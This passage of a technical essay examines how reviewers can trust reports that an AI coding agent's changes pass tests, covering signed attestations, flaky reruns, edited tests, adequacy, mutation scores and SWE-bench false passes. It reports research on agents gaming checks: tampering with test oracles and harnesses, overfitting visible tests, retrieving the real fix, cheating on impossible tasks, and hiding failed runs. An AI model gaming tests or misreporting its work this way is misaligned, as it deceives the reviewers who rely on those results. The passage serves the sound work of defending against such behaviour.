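To protect the result as well, the project has to make the comparison somewhere the agent's code doesn't run. One machine could run the shop's program while another holds the tests. The second machine sends an order for €110 of goods, receives a price, compares it with the expected price and writes the predicate. The agent's code can still return a wrong price, but it can't change the comparison. The tests and the script that writes the predicate should come from a repository the agent can't write to, and the second machine must treat everything it receives as untrusted data.

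This design suits tests that use the program from outside, for example through web requests. Most of the shop's 214 tests call functions directly, so somebody would have to rewrite them, and they would run more slowly. A project might reasonably do this only for its most important rules, such as prices and payments. Even then, a program can return the right answers just because someone wrote it to fit the particular inputs in the tests.

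### One green run among several

Suppose the agent's commit also makes the program load a customer's voucher while it calculates the price. The voucher doesn't always arrive in time, so one test fails in 70% of runs. If the project allows three attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one passing run is 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%. With ten attempts it is 97%.

Developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The cause may be the test, the environment or the program. In this example the program is at fault, and customers would lose their vouchers at checkout.

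Teams often retry failed runs because false alarms add up. If each of 214 tests wrongly fails once in a thousand runs, about 19% of runs will fail even when nothing is wrong with the code. A test tool can retry a failed test within the run and report a pass if a later try succeeds. A workflow can repeat the whole test command, and a person or bot can ask the platform to rerun the job. Only the platform's rerun raises the attempt number in the certificate, so the certificate doesn't show the other retries.

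*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) measured reruns in 1,960 open-source Java projects from September 2023 to August 2024. Of about 4.9 million builds, 3.2% had more than one attempt. Most of these had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval. Of the remaining 52,610, 67.73% were flaky, meaning that at least one job failed in one attempt and succeeded in another. They came from 1,005 projects, just over half the total. Flaky tests caused 65% of the flaky failures, and network problems 16%.

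The flaky builds make up about 0.7% of all builds in the data, but the true share is probably higher, because Ge and Zhang could identify a flaky build only if someone had rerun it, and developers have little reason to rerun a build that passed. In a preliminary analysis, 99% of the flaky jobs succeeded within five reruns. If a project retries up to five times, nearly all such failures will therefore end up reported as passes, whether the cause is a bad connection or a real intermittent fault.

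In OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project, a developer can write "recheck" in a review to make the CI system test the same change again. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Project Flakiness*, found 29,911 failed builds between June 2023 and June 2024 for which another build of the same unchanged version succeeded. About 55% of the OpenStack projects that use its main CI system had flaky failures that also appeared in other projects. According to the older study *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023), only 42% of 36,783 rechecked failures in OpenStack eventually passed, some after several rechecks.

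Discarded runs can reverse the meaning of a green result. Suppose that in a project with flaky tests, a sound change passes 80% of runs and a faulty one passes 30%. A green first run is then 2.7 times as likely with a sound change as with a faulty one. If the reviewer knows only that at least one of three attempts was green, the ratio falls to 1.5, because a sound change achieves this 99.2% of the time and a faulty one 65.7%. But if the reviewer learns that two red runs preceded the green one, the result is 4.6 times as likely with the faulty change, even though the signed predicate could be identical in all three cases.

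### Finding the runs that nobody attested

A signature covers one statement and doesn't reveal whether there are others. A transparency log such as Sigstore's helps in part, because it is a public record that exposes any attempt by its operator to alter or delete old entries. But it contains only what somebody submitted, so if the shop's workflow signs only after a passing run, the failed runs leave no entry. Private repositories that use GitHub's own signing instance have no such log. SLSA recommends transparency logs for a different purpose, to help detect stolen signing keys.

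The attempt number in the certificate's run address is a better clue, since a 3 means there were two earlier attempts. Those attempts may have been harmless. In the data that Ge and Zhang collected, about two-thirds of the builds with more than one attempt had first stopped to wait for approval. The reviewer can look up each attempt on GitHub, but GitHub keeps a project's build history for only three months by default. An auditor who arrives a year later will still see the 3 but may be unable to find out what happened in attempts 1 and 2.

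Attempt numbers also restart at 1 when the agent pushes a new commit, even one that changes only a comment, because GitHub starts a new run. GitHub numbers each workflow's runs, so a reviewer can look for gaps between the attested run numbers. A gap is a reason to ask about the missing runs but doesn't prove that any were withheld, since runs for other pull requests are numbered in the same sequence.

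Attesting every run is more reliable. The signing job runs after the tests whether they passed or failed, and the verifier requires a statement for each attempt up to the latest. It treats a missing statement as a failure, since a crashed or cancelled job may not produce one. The project also has to turn off retries within a run or record them in an extra field. Attesting every run produces many more signatures, contrary to GitHub's advice on test builds, but a reviewer who needs to know about failures needs the failed runs too.

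Scientists can leave out unfavourable runs in the same way. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) propose that researchers submit a signed record tying the numbers in a paper to the computation that produced them. When a run ends, their tool, K-Veritas, registers it with an outside service, even if the run failed or was interrupted. The final record gives the number of runs and how many the researcher kept. Keita and Homan acknowledge that the tool can't count runs performed without it.

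Coding agents leave a similar gap. The shop's agent may have run the tests forty times in its own working environment before it opened the pull request. Most of those runs were probably ordinary development, but an agent that tries many versions and submits the first one that passes is selecting partly for luck. Keita and Homan suggest recording an agent's actions in a hash chain, a log in which each entry includes a digest of the one before, so that later changes are detectable. The system must write each entry before letting the action take effect. They reject the simpler option of having the agent keep its own log, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip an entry.

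### Confirming that the run took place

A reviewer who doubts a reported run can fetch the commit and run the tests again on another machine, either directly or through a CI system the reviewer controls. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an AI agent that does this on request during a review and returns logs, execution traces and performance figures.

Re-execution removes the need to trust the original signer's account. It can also show how often the tests fail. If a fault makes a fraction *p* of runs fail, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The voucher fault, which makes 70% of runs fail, would go undetected in five runs only 0.2% of the time. A fault that makes 5% of runs fail would go undetected in five runs 77% of the time, and the reviewer would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

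The shop's tests finish in minutes, so a few extra runs take little time. Reruns take more computing time on large projects. *Characterizing Recheck Builds in Continuous Integration* estimates that OpenStack has wasted 187.4 years of computing time on rechecks that failed again. The reviewer also needs a sandbox for the agent's code and access to any services and passwords the tests require.

Re-execution still assumes that the second environment resembles the first closely enough. When the two results disagree, the cause may be a false report or a flaky test, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* names flaky tests as a critical concern for this kind of evidence. Matching results can also mislead, because tested code that can alter the result on the first machine can do the same on the second. Repeating the run therefore doesn't replace separating the tested code from the program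 that records its result.

A runtime trace records what a job did while it ran. cicd-sensor's *Attestation predicate* documents a monitoring tool that lists the network addresses a job contacted, the domain names it looked up and the security rules it triggered. The tool also records the commit, the run and attempt numbers, and when monitoring began and ended. For the shop, such a trace could show that a test had contacted the carrier's live service. It could also show that a job that normally takes four minutes had ended after twenty seconds, which might have exposed the gate Jeon describes.

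The trace doesn't contain test results. Its result field can read "passed", "detected" or "terminated", so "passed" refers to the security rules. The tool also omits file access and the details of individual events. Its makers say there is no settled standard for such records. A project has to install the monitor on its runners, sign the trace in a later step and accept that it may disclose internal network names. The reviewer has to know what a normal run looks like and assume that nothing in the job interfered with the monitor.

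K-Veritas combines a trace with a signature from outside. A researcher puts `kveritas run` in front of the usual command. The tool computes digests of the source files before and after the run, captures the program's output, and measures processor and memory use every second. It reduces the whole record to one digest and sends that to a service, which signs it with a key the researcher never holds. In the formula that Keita and Homan use for the guarantee, *R* is the record the tool made, *R\** is the record someone presents for checking, and σ\* is the signature that comes with it:

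Pr[Verify(*R\**, σ\*) = 1 and *R\** ≠ *R*] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

The chance that an altered record passes the check is at most the chance of forging a signature (ε_sig) plus the chance of finding two records with the same digest (ε_hash). Both are practically zero. But this bound covers only changes to *R* and assumes that *R* was accurate to begin with. The tool creates *R* on the researcher's own machine, and the service can't check the contents because it receives only a digest. Keita and Homan say that a compromised operating system or dishonest firmware could feed the tool false measurements. The tool also reads the results from the program's printed output. If the shop ran its tests through K-Veritas, the record would tie the printed word "PASSED" to that run without establishing that the tests had passed.

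The measurements of processor and memory use are also more useful for long computations than for short tests. One published record covers more than two hours of training a small language model, with 7,200 samples. Another covers a 1.8-second run with eight samples, and the tool reported too little data to judge it. Many test suites are closer in length to the second run. K-Veritas is new, and its public registry held 43 records when Keita and Homan submitted their paper.

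The K-Veritas paper names hardware-backed attestation as the next step. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's operating system can't read or alter. The processor computes a digest of the software it loads and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier who knows the expected digest can confirm that a particular test environment started on a genuine processor, without trusting the company that operates the machine. That would address the false measurements that K-Veritas can't rule out.

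Hardware attestation needs suitable hardware and a test environment that the project can rebuild exactly, so that verifiers know which digest to expect. Verifiers still have to trust the manufacturer and assume that the processor's protection has no exploitable flaw. The digest normally covers only what the processor loaded at the start, so the test environment has to record the agent's commit when fetching it. If the agent's code then runs inside the protected area next to the program that writes the result, it can interfere with that program as it could on an ordinary runner.

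## Whether the tests still check what they checked before

Suppose all 214 of the shop's tests did pass on the first attempt. Those tests came from the agent's commit. The commit's digest doesn't show whether they match the tests in the main version, and the predicate lists only test names. The attestation describes only the commit's tests, so somebody has to compare them with the main version's tests to establish premise 4, that the tests still check what the reviewer believes they check.

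### An edited test under an old name

Before the agent's change, the shop had the following test. The function `order` builds an order with the given value of goods and free shipping.

```js
test("discount applies to a large order", () => {
  expect(discount(order(200))).toBe(20);
  expect(discount(order(199.99))).toBe(0);
});
```

The request makes the second check wrong, because an order of €199.99 should now get a discount. The agent therefore has to edit the test, and it writes this:

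```js
test("discount applies to a large order", () => {
  expect(discount(order(150))).toBe(15);
  expect(discount(order(50))).toBe(0);
});
```

In a diff, this looks like routine maintenance: the threshold went down, so the numbers in the test went down too. The test still passes under its old name, and its entry in `passedTests` is unchanged.

But the old test checked the threshold to the cent. If the program discounts totals of X or more, the old test passed only when X was above €199.99 and no more than €200. The agent's version passes for any X above €50 and up to €150. An equally precise test of the €100 threshold would check €99.99 and €100, and the agent's `total > 100` would fail it at exactly €100. The next section discusses this fault.

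The agent may not have meant to hide anything, since a hurried programmer might pick the same round numbers, but the reviewer's difficulty is the same either way. Sion and April (2026) write in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that the producer of the code may have written, selected or adjusted the passing tests.

### Same name, same bytes, same meaning

People who call a test "unchanged" may mean that it has the same name in the report, the same bytes in its file, or the same meaning. Two versions have the same meaning if they pass and fail for the same program behaviour. The threshold test changed meaning under the same name. Someone may also rename a test without changing its contents. A verifier that compares lists of names will then raise a false alarm, because one name is missing and another is new.

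Identical bytes are stronger evidence than an identical name, and a digest can establish them. But a test file usually depends on other things, and a change to any of them can alter what the test checks while the file's digest stays the same:

- A fixture is the prepared data that a test starts from. If a test loads a sample basket worth €199.99 and expects no discount, the agent can make it pass by editing the basket to €50.
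- A helper is a function that several tests share. One that used to compare a price with the expected price might now only check that the price is a number.
- A mock is a stand-in for a real component. If a mock of the carrier's service used to charge €4.90 and now charges nothing, no test that uses it will include shipping in the total.
- A snapshot is a stored copy of earlier output, which the test compares with the current output. Jest has an option that overwrites stored snapshots with whatever the program now produces.
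- A skip condition turns a test off in some circumstances, for example when an environment variable is missing. The variable may be set outside the commit, in the CI platform's settings.
- The test runner's configuration can make an import load a different file. A test that appears to call the real discount function may then be calling a simplified copy.

Even if all of these stay the same, a test can lose its meaning because the program has changed. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from jsoup, a Java library that reads and writes web pages. A developer changed how the library lays out its output over several lines. A test named `unwrap()` still passed, but only because it removed all line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text, so the new layout could not affect the result. The developer rewrote the test to compare the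 formatted text. Shang and colleagues call such a test stale, meaning it still passes but no longer meaningfully checks the updated behaviour.

The bytes of a test file often change without changing what the tests check. To build a collection of test-maintenance tasks, Shang and colleagues ran the tests of 6,169 commits that had changed both program code and tests, and kept 561. In about half of the rejected commits, the test changes had no measurable effect on results or on which lines ran, as when files were reorganised or comments edited. This doesn't prove that the tests still checked the same things, because a weakened assertion can run the same lines and still pass.

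Tools can recognise some of these cases. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared tests before and after each pull request in a large set of Java projects. They ignored comments and blank lines, and used a tool that recognises renamed and moved tests. They also counted a test as modified if its text was the same but the calls and assertions it reached had changed, which catches some edited helpers. Their analysis follows helpers within the same test class, but can't detect a rewritten snapshot or a changed setting on the CI platform. No tool can decide for every pair of tests whether they have the same meaning, because this is in general as hard as deciding whether two programs always behave alike.

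### Test-oracle tampering and its frequency

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, such as an assertion, an expected value or a stored snapshot. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses the term test-oracle tampering for an agent's changes to the oracle that judges its work. The team trains its Qwen language models on programming tasks that reward passing the tests. It identified seven ways a model might earn that reward without solving the task as intended, and had an automated reviewer look for them in the attempts of one model, Qwen-Turbo. Across all attempts, 59.99% passed.

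| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-oracle tampering | Changes tests, fixtures, snapshots, assertions, skips or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes the test configuration or environment, such as test selection, timeouts or retries | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Visible-test overfitting | Writes code to suit the inputs, names or expected values in tests it can see | 30.00% | 51.62% |
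| Evaluator-aware patching | Chooses its changes by reasoning about how the grading works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Repository-history mining | Reconstructs the fix from the project's Git history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtains the real fix, for example by downloading the original pull request's changes | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| External fix lookup | Searches outside sources for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |

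The first two rows cover the routes listed above, one for edits to tests, fixtures and snapshots and the other for edits to the runner's configuration. Attempts that made either kind of edit passed less often than average. The Qwen Team suggest that their hardened training environment had reduced the advantage of such shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the model used them mainly on tasks it couldn't solve.

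These shares are a poor estimate of how often agents weaken tests in ordinary work, because they come from one model in training that rewarded a pass. The category "oracle tampering" is also broader than its name suggests. In the team's example, the model added a new file to the test folder of Django, a web framework, to reproduce the bug it was working on, and did not weaken any tests.

Other researchers classify test edits differently. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every run in which a model edited the test files as reward hacking, and reports that some of these runs had a correct answer. That rule suits an experiment whose instructions prohibit such edits, but in the shop example it would count a perfect update of the threshold test as reward hacking. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, distinguishes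 between whether tampering occurred and whether it was effective. Its grading system discards the agent's edits to the hidden test files and restores the reference versions, so an agent gains nothing by weakening one of those tests.

The highest rates come from tasks designed to provoke this behaviour. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests contradict the written task, so an agent that follows the task can't pass them. GPT-5, the highest-scoring model there, cheated on 54.0% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects. Newer models have replaced it, and few ordinary tasks are impossible, so the figure mainly shows how models of that period behaved when following the task meant failing the tests.

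The best evidence for everyday work comes from Milanese and colleagues, who compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Agents had left detectable traces in 18,375 of them. Among pull requests that changed tests, after accounting for project and size of change, those with traces modified an existing test 5 to 8 percentage points less often than those without, and deleted one 1 to 4 points less often. They added new tests more often.

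*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1,500 of 4,882 pull requests by agents, or 31%, modified existing tests. Reviewers of agent-written code will therefore see such edits regularly, and most of the edits are probably innocent.

Milanese and colleagues also looked for tests that lost every explicit check. This happened to 0.79% of the tests that agent-supported pull requests modified (458 of 57,858) and 0.49% of those that other pull requests modified (1,658 of 336,752). But a few pull requests accounted for many of the losses, and using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that in a typical project agents caused such losses less often than people did. In seven projects, however, agents clearly caused them more often. Some of the losses may also be harmless, because the count includes tests whose checks moved into a helper. Milanese and colleagues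 conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

That count would miss the shop's edit, because the threshold test had two assertions both before and after the change. The edit would instead fall among the modified tests that had at least one assertion removed or rewritten. Milanese and colleagues found no difference between agents and people on this measure, at about 14% each. They say that the measure doesn't show whether an edit made a test weaker or stronger. Their data also include only merged pull requests, so they omit any weakened tests that reviewers rejected.

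There is less evidence about fixtures and snapshots. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 sets of changes that agents made to test files and found that the added lines in 80.2% of them contained weak checks or none. They read only the changes, so these files may already have contained good assertions, and they left out fixtures and snapshots.

### A signed comparison of old and new tests

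A second attestation could give the reviewer what the first one lacks. Its subject would again be the agent's commit, and its predicate would describe how the tests in that commit differ from those in the approved version. The shop could define a predicate of its own for this, with contents such as these:

```json
"predicate": {
  "baseCommit": { "gitCommit": "a70f35c2..." },
  "testFolder": {
    "before": { "gitTree": "51be..." },
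    "after":  { "gitTree": "c8d4..." }
  },
  "changedTestFiles": ["test/discount.test.js"],
  "changedSupportFiles": [],
  "oldTestsOnNewCode": {
    "passed": 213,
    "failed": ["discount applies to a large order"],
    "couldNotRun": []
  }
}
```

The base commit should be the approved main version from which the agent started. If the workflow compared the agent's last commit only with the one before it, the agent could weaken a test in one commit and change the program in the next, and the comparison would find no edited tests. The workflow also has to repeat the comparison whenever the agent pushes new commits. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) reports that after opening a pull request, Devin returned to test files in 59% of cases, Claude in 34% and Codex in 4%.

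The two tree digests cover every file in the test folder, so if they match, nothing in the folder has changed. But support files can be outside that folder. For example, Jest looks for some mocks in folders beside the program's own code, and its settings may be in `package.json`. The project therefore has to list which files count as support. If the list is incomplete, a support file can change without the check detecting it.

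To fill in the last field, the workflow checks out the agent's commit, replaces its tests and support files with those from the base commit, and runs the tests. The grading system in *FrogNano* works similarly, and Shang and colleagues built the same combination of new code and old tests for each of their tasks. They kept the new versions of the build settings and other resource files, which is sensible for studying honest developers, but a reviewer worried about tampering also has to restore the old test settings. The shop can't do this by restoring the old `package.json`, because the new code may need packages that only the new version lists. Keeping the test settings in a separate file avoids the conflict.

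Some old tests won't run. If the request involved renaming a function, every test that calls it by the old name will stop with an error. The predicate therefore needs a separate list for tests that could not run, so nobody mistakes them for passes or for evidence of a fault.

Anyone who has both commits can recompute the statement's digests and list of changed files, so the reviewer needn't trust the signer for them. For these, the signature mainly helps a program or a later auditor without access to the repository. But the job writes the result of the old tests, and the agent's code could falsify it, so the precautions from the previous section also apply to that result.

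There is some evidence that the old tests' result is useful. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) studied what happens when an agent builds on code that an earlier agent changed. Whether earlier tests still passed predicted when the earlier change would hinder the next task, while none of the code's structural properties did.

### Judging the difference

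Refusing any agent's pull request that changes an existing test would avoid this work, but it would also block every correct solution to the shop's request. The old threshold test expects no discount at €199.99, and the owner has asked for one. If the agent had left the test alone and all 214 tests had passed, the program would still give no discount at €199.99. A passing result with no edited tests is therefore a warning sign when a request changes behaviour that the tests cover.

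Such requests are not unusual. In 172 of the 314 tasks (54.8%) that Shang and colleagues kept, the change to the program broke at least one test that the developer then had to update. The share among all commits is probably lower, because they selected commits in which the developer had edited tests.

The signed comparison can't make the judgement either. Here is how the two versions of the threshold test behave with the two versions of the program:

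| | Old program | Agent's program |
|---|---|---|
| Old test (€200 and €199.99) | Passes | Fails at €199.99 |
| Agent's test (€150 and €50) | Fails at €150 | Passes |

This is the pattern a reviewer would hope to see. The old test fails because the rule has changed, and the new test fails on the old program, so it responds to the change. But a careful test at €100 and €99.99, together with a correct program, would produce the same pattern. The reviewer has to read the edited lines to find out that the check at the threshold is gone.

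The comparison does help the reviewer decide which lines to read and what to ask about them. If an old test fails on the new code and the request explains why, the edit was necessary, and the reviewer should check that the new version is as exact as the old one. If the request doesn't explain the failure, the change may have broken something. For example, lowering a discount threshold shouldn't make a test of expired vouchers fail, so an edit to that test would need a good explanation. If the old version of an edited test still passes on the new code, the agent may have renamed something, improved a stale test as the jsoup developer did, or removed a check. The reviewer should ask why the agent made the edit, and also why it deleted any test that still passed.

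Stale tests are the hardest to find because they don't appear in any list of changes or failures. Shang and colleagues gave their tasks to seven combinations of coding agent and language model. On average, the agents found about 68% of the broken tests that the developers had updated, but only 42% of the stale ones. They mostly ran the tests and repaired whatever failed, and stale tests don't fail. The reviewer can't count on the agent to point out stale tests, and has to look for unchanged tests of the behaviour that the request was meant to change.

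How long this takes depends on the size of the change. The median task that Shang and colleagues collected involved three test methods, and the largest involved 74. The shop's reviewer has to read one entry in the list of failures and three changed numbers. The request gives a threshold of €100, but the edited test checks only €150 and €50, so the reviewer can write checks at €100 and €99.99 or ask the agent to add them.

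## Whether the tests would catch a fault

The agent's program passes the edited threshold test at €150 and €50 but gives no discount at exactly €100, although the owner asked for one from €100 upwards. None of the shop's 214 tests uses an order of exactly €100, so they all pass. Premise 5, that the tests would fail if the code had a relevant fault, is false here.

Test adequacy is how well a set of tests would expose faults in the code it exercises. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of the research, defines an adequacy criterion as a function that takes a program, a specification and a set of tests, and returns a degree of adequacy between 0 and 1. A project can use a criterion as a stopping rule, for example by writing tests until they have run every line. The degree of adequacy doesn't depend on whether the tests pass, so an attested result can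 come from tests of any adequacy. The test-result predicate has no field for adequacy.

### What passing tests can prove

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) described a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester could try only a negligible fraction of them and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never show that it has none.

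People often quote that conclusion without his argument, which was about a mechanism treated as a black box, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. His remedy was to take the mechanism's internal structure into account.

A small function can have so few possible inputs that all of them can be tested. If shipping is free and no order exceeds €10,000, the shop's discount function has a million possible inputs, one for each cent, and a computer can test them all in seconds. But somebody would have to supply the right answer for each one. If shipping can also cost anything up to €50, there are five billion combinations.

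*Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) proves that tests can demonstrate the absence of errors if the rule for choosing them has two properties. *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) states the definitions formally. Let *D* be the set of all inputs, and let OK(*d*) mean that the program gives the right output for input *d*. A test set *T* is successful if OK(*t*) holds for every *t* in *T*. A selection criterion *C* is a condition that a test set must satisfy, such as "contains at least one order over €100".

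- *C* is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict, so that either all of them succeed or all of them fail.
- *C* is valid if, whenever the program gets some input wrong, at least one test set that satisfies *C* fails.

If *C* has both properties, one successful test set that satisfies *C* proves the program correct. Suppose the program were wrong for some input. Validity implies that some test set satisfying *C* would fail. Reliability implies that all of them would then fail, including the one that succeeded, which is a contradiction.

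The agent's program shows how a criterion can have one property without the other. Suppose the criterion for testing free shipping is "two orders, one over €100 and one of €100 or less". The program passes with orders of €150 and €50 but fails with orders of €150 and €100. Both pairs satisfy the criterion, so it is valid but not reliable. If the criterion is instead "two orders, one over €100 and one under €100", every pair passes because none can include the faulty case, an order of exactly €100. This criterion is reliable but not valid. Under either criterion, the tests can pass even though the program is wrong.

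According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements. *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* (2007), a textbook chapter, explains that proving a test suite adequate in this sense is as hard as proving the program correct. In practice, it says, testers settle for criteria that identify gaps in a suite.

Passing tests therefore show that code is correct only under a further assumption. Bougé describes one from later work by Weyuker and Ostrand, which he calls a uniformity hypothesis. The tester divides the inputs into groups and assumes that within each group the program is either right for every input or wrong for every input. One test per group is then enough. Orders of up to €100 don't form such a group, because the program is right at €99.99 and wrong at €100, but anyone who relies on the agent's two checks implicitly assumes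 that they do.

A reviewer can support a uniformity hypothesis by reading the code. If the function gives a 10% discount at or above one fixed total and nothing below it, only that amount remains to be checked. Tests at €99.99 and €100 show whether it is correct for every order with free shipping, because no price lies between the two. Combined with reading the code, these two tests prove more than a thousand tests at round numbers would alone. The proof would fail if the function contained a second condition that the reviewer had overlooked.

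### Coverage and mutation scores for the threshold test

The agent's function might look like this:

```js
function discount({ goods, shipping }) {
  const total = goods + shipping;
  if (total > 100) {
    return goods * 0.1;
  }
  return 0;
}
```

A coverage tool records which parts of a program run during the tests. Statement coverage is the percentage of statements that ran, and line coverage is the percentage of lines. Branch coverage is the percentage of possible control transfers that the tests exercised, so an `if` is fully covered only when its condition has been both true and false. The order of €150 runs the line that calculates 10%, and the order of €50 runs the line that returns zero, so line and branch coverage are both 100% even though the code still contains the fault.

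Coverage helps find code that no test has run, since no test can expose a fault in a line it never reaches. But it doesn't measure whether anyone checked the output. If the agent had kept the two calls to `discount` and removed both comparisons, coverage would still be 100%. This matters for agent-written tests because Banik and colleagues found weak checks or none in most of the test changes they read. Coverage also can't reveal a missing rule, because it counts only code that exists. Goodenough and Gerhart had already shown by example that running every statement, every condition or even every path through a program is usually not enough.

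Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests notice faults. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small planted fault, and runs the tests on each copy. If a test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. Otherwise it survives. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants killed, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original. Here are four mutants of the agent's function with the result for each of its two test orders:

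| Mutant | €150 order (expected €15) | €50 order (expected €0) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total >= 100` | €15 | €0 | Survives |
| `total > 200` | €0 | €0 | Killed |
| `total < 100` | €0 | €5 | Killed |
| No reduction: returns 0 in both cases | €0 | €0 | Killed |

The tests detect three of the four mutants, a score of 75%. The surviving mutant, `total >= 100`, is the threshold the owner asked for, apart from how it treats shipping. The tests pass with both the wrong comparison and the right one, so a passing result gives the reviewer no reason to prefer either.

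The mutation tool treats the agent's program as the original and every mutant as a fault, so it can't show that here the mutant is correct and the original is wrong. It can only report that changing `>` to `>=` didn't affect the test results. The two versions behave differently only when the total is exactly €100, so the reviewer tests an order for that amount, using the €10 discount given in the request as the expected result. The agent's program returns zero, so the new test fails and the reviewer finds the fault.

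The expected value has to come from the request. If the agent instead ran its program and copied the output into the same test, the test would expect a discount of zero at €100. It would pass on the agent's program and kill the surviving mutant, raising the mutation score to 100%. The test would then enforce the fault by failing when a later developer corrected the comparison.

A perfect score can also mislead when the expected values are right. Suppose the agent corrects the condition to `total >= 100` and the tests cover €150, €50 and €100. They kill the corresponding four mutants, but they would also pass if the condition were `total >= 60`. A test at €99.99 would catch that fault, but a tool that never plants it won't reveal that the test is missing. The score measures how well the tests detect planted faults, and it predicts how well they detect real faults only as far as the two are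 alike.

Some surviving mutants are harmless. Because prices are in whole cents, `total > 100` and `total >= 100.01` always give the same answer, and no test could tell them apart. Someone has to recognise such cases, so a list of the surviving mutants is more useful to a reviewer than the percentage. The computing time is manageable if the tool mutates only the lines the agent changed. Running every test on every mutant takes a few minutes for the discount function, but would take 250 hours for a whole program with 5,000 mutants and a three-minute test run.

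### Treating 214 passes as a sample

A statistician might read the 214 passes differently. Suppose each test were an order drawn at random from those that customers really place, with a correct expected result. If the program mishandles a fraction *p* of real orders, the formula for repeated runs gives the chance that *n* independent orders all pass, (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% for 214 orders gives an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

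*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/214) ≈ 1.4%

If the 214 tests were random orders and the true failure rate were above about 1.4%, there would be a more than 95% chance of at least one test failing. Even under these ideal conditions, the bound is loose, since a shop with 10,000 orders a month could still mishandle about 140 of them. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 random orders without a failure.

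Zhu and colleagues call random testing representative when the inputs follow the distribution of real use. The shop's tests aren't representative, because people and agents picked the inputs on purpose. The real failure rate may be well below the bound if a careful tester picked awkward orders much more often than customers place them, or well above it if an agent picked easy round numbers. The attestation doesn't show which of these applies.

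The number 214 is also misleading for this change because most of the shop's tests cover other things, such as vouchers and stock levels. Only two test orders are relevant to the threshold. Even if they had been random draws, the formula with *n* = 2 would give an upper bound of 78%.

The tests would also have to be drawn independently of the program, but the agent could run them and revise its code until they passed. After that, even tests that began as a random sample would no longer measure how the program handles orders the agent has never seen.

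The shop could get a proper sample by drawing past orders at random after the agent has finished and working out the right discounts separately. Past orders would be an imperfect guide to future ones, because some customers will probably add an item to reach the new threshold, making orders near €100 more common. A random sample is also a poor way to look for a fault at a single value. If 0.3% of orders came to exactly €100, a sample of 214 would miss all of them 53% of the time, whereas a single test at €100 would always cover that case.

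### Agents' patches that passed and were wrong

Researchers can use benchmarks for coding agents to measure how often passing tests miss a real fault, because each task comes with the project developers' solution, which they can compare with the agent's. SWE-bench, the best known, consists of 2,294 resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and submits a patch, a set of edits to that code. The benchmark then runs tests from the developers' fix. Some must change from failing to passing, and others must keep passing. The agent doesn't see these tests, so when a wrong patch passes, the cause is usually weak tests rather than tampering.

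Two studies from 2025 looked for such patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) used a language model to write additional tests for two subsets of the benchmark, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks screened by professional developers). When the developers' solution and an agent's patch behaved differently on a new test, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. On those tasks, the new tests showed that 170 of 599 accepted patches (28.4%) in Lite were wrong, as were 92 of 584 (15.7%) in Verified. These percentages cover only the tasks with insufficient tests, so they overstate the rate for the whole benchmark.

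One of these tasks, from the Python charting library seaborn, was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its two columns, `x` and `y`. The project's test used data with gaps in both columns. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each column separately, then stopped with an error if the columns had different lengths. It passed the project's test but failed when only `x` had a gap. As in the shop example, the tests lacked the one kind of input on which the correct and faulty programs behave differently.

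Yu and colleagues also found that the benchmark often misread its own test logs, for example by treating a log message as a test name. Correcting this exposed more wrongly accepted patches. Counting both causes, they found 345 such patches across the two subsets. The log-reading errors belong under premise 3, since the benchmark recorded the wrong results for those tests.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had edited for the fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. A project can avoid this weakness by running its whole suite, as the shop does.

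Wang and colleagues then used PatchDiff, a tool in which a language model writes tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It found that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' solution. The share of wrong patches is much lower, since two correct programs can differ in details nobody specified. They examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong, 4 were correct and 51 were impossible to judge with confidence. Extrapolating from the 22, they estimated that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong.

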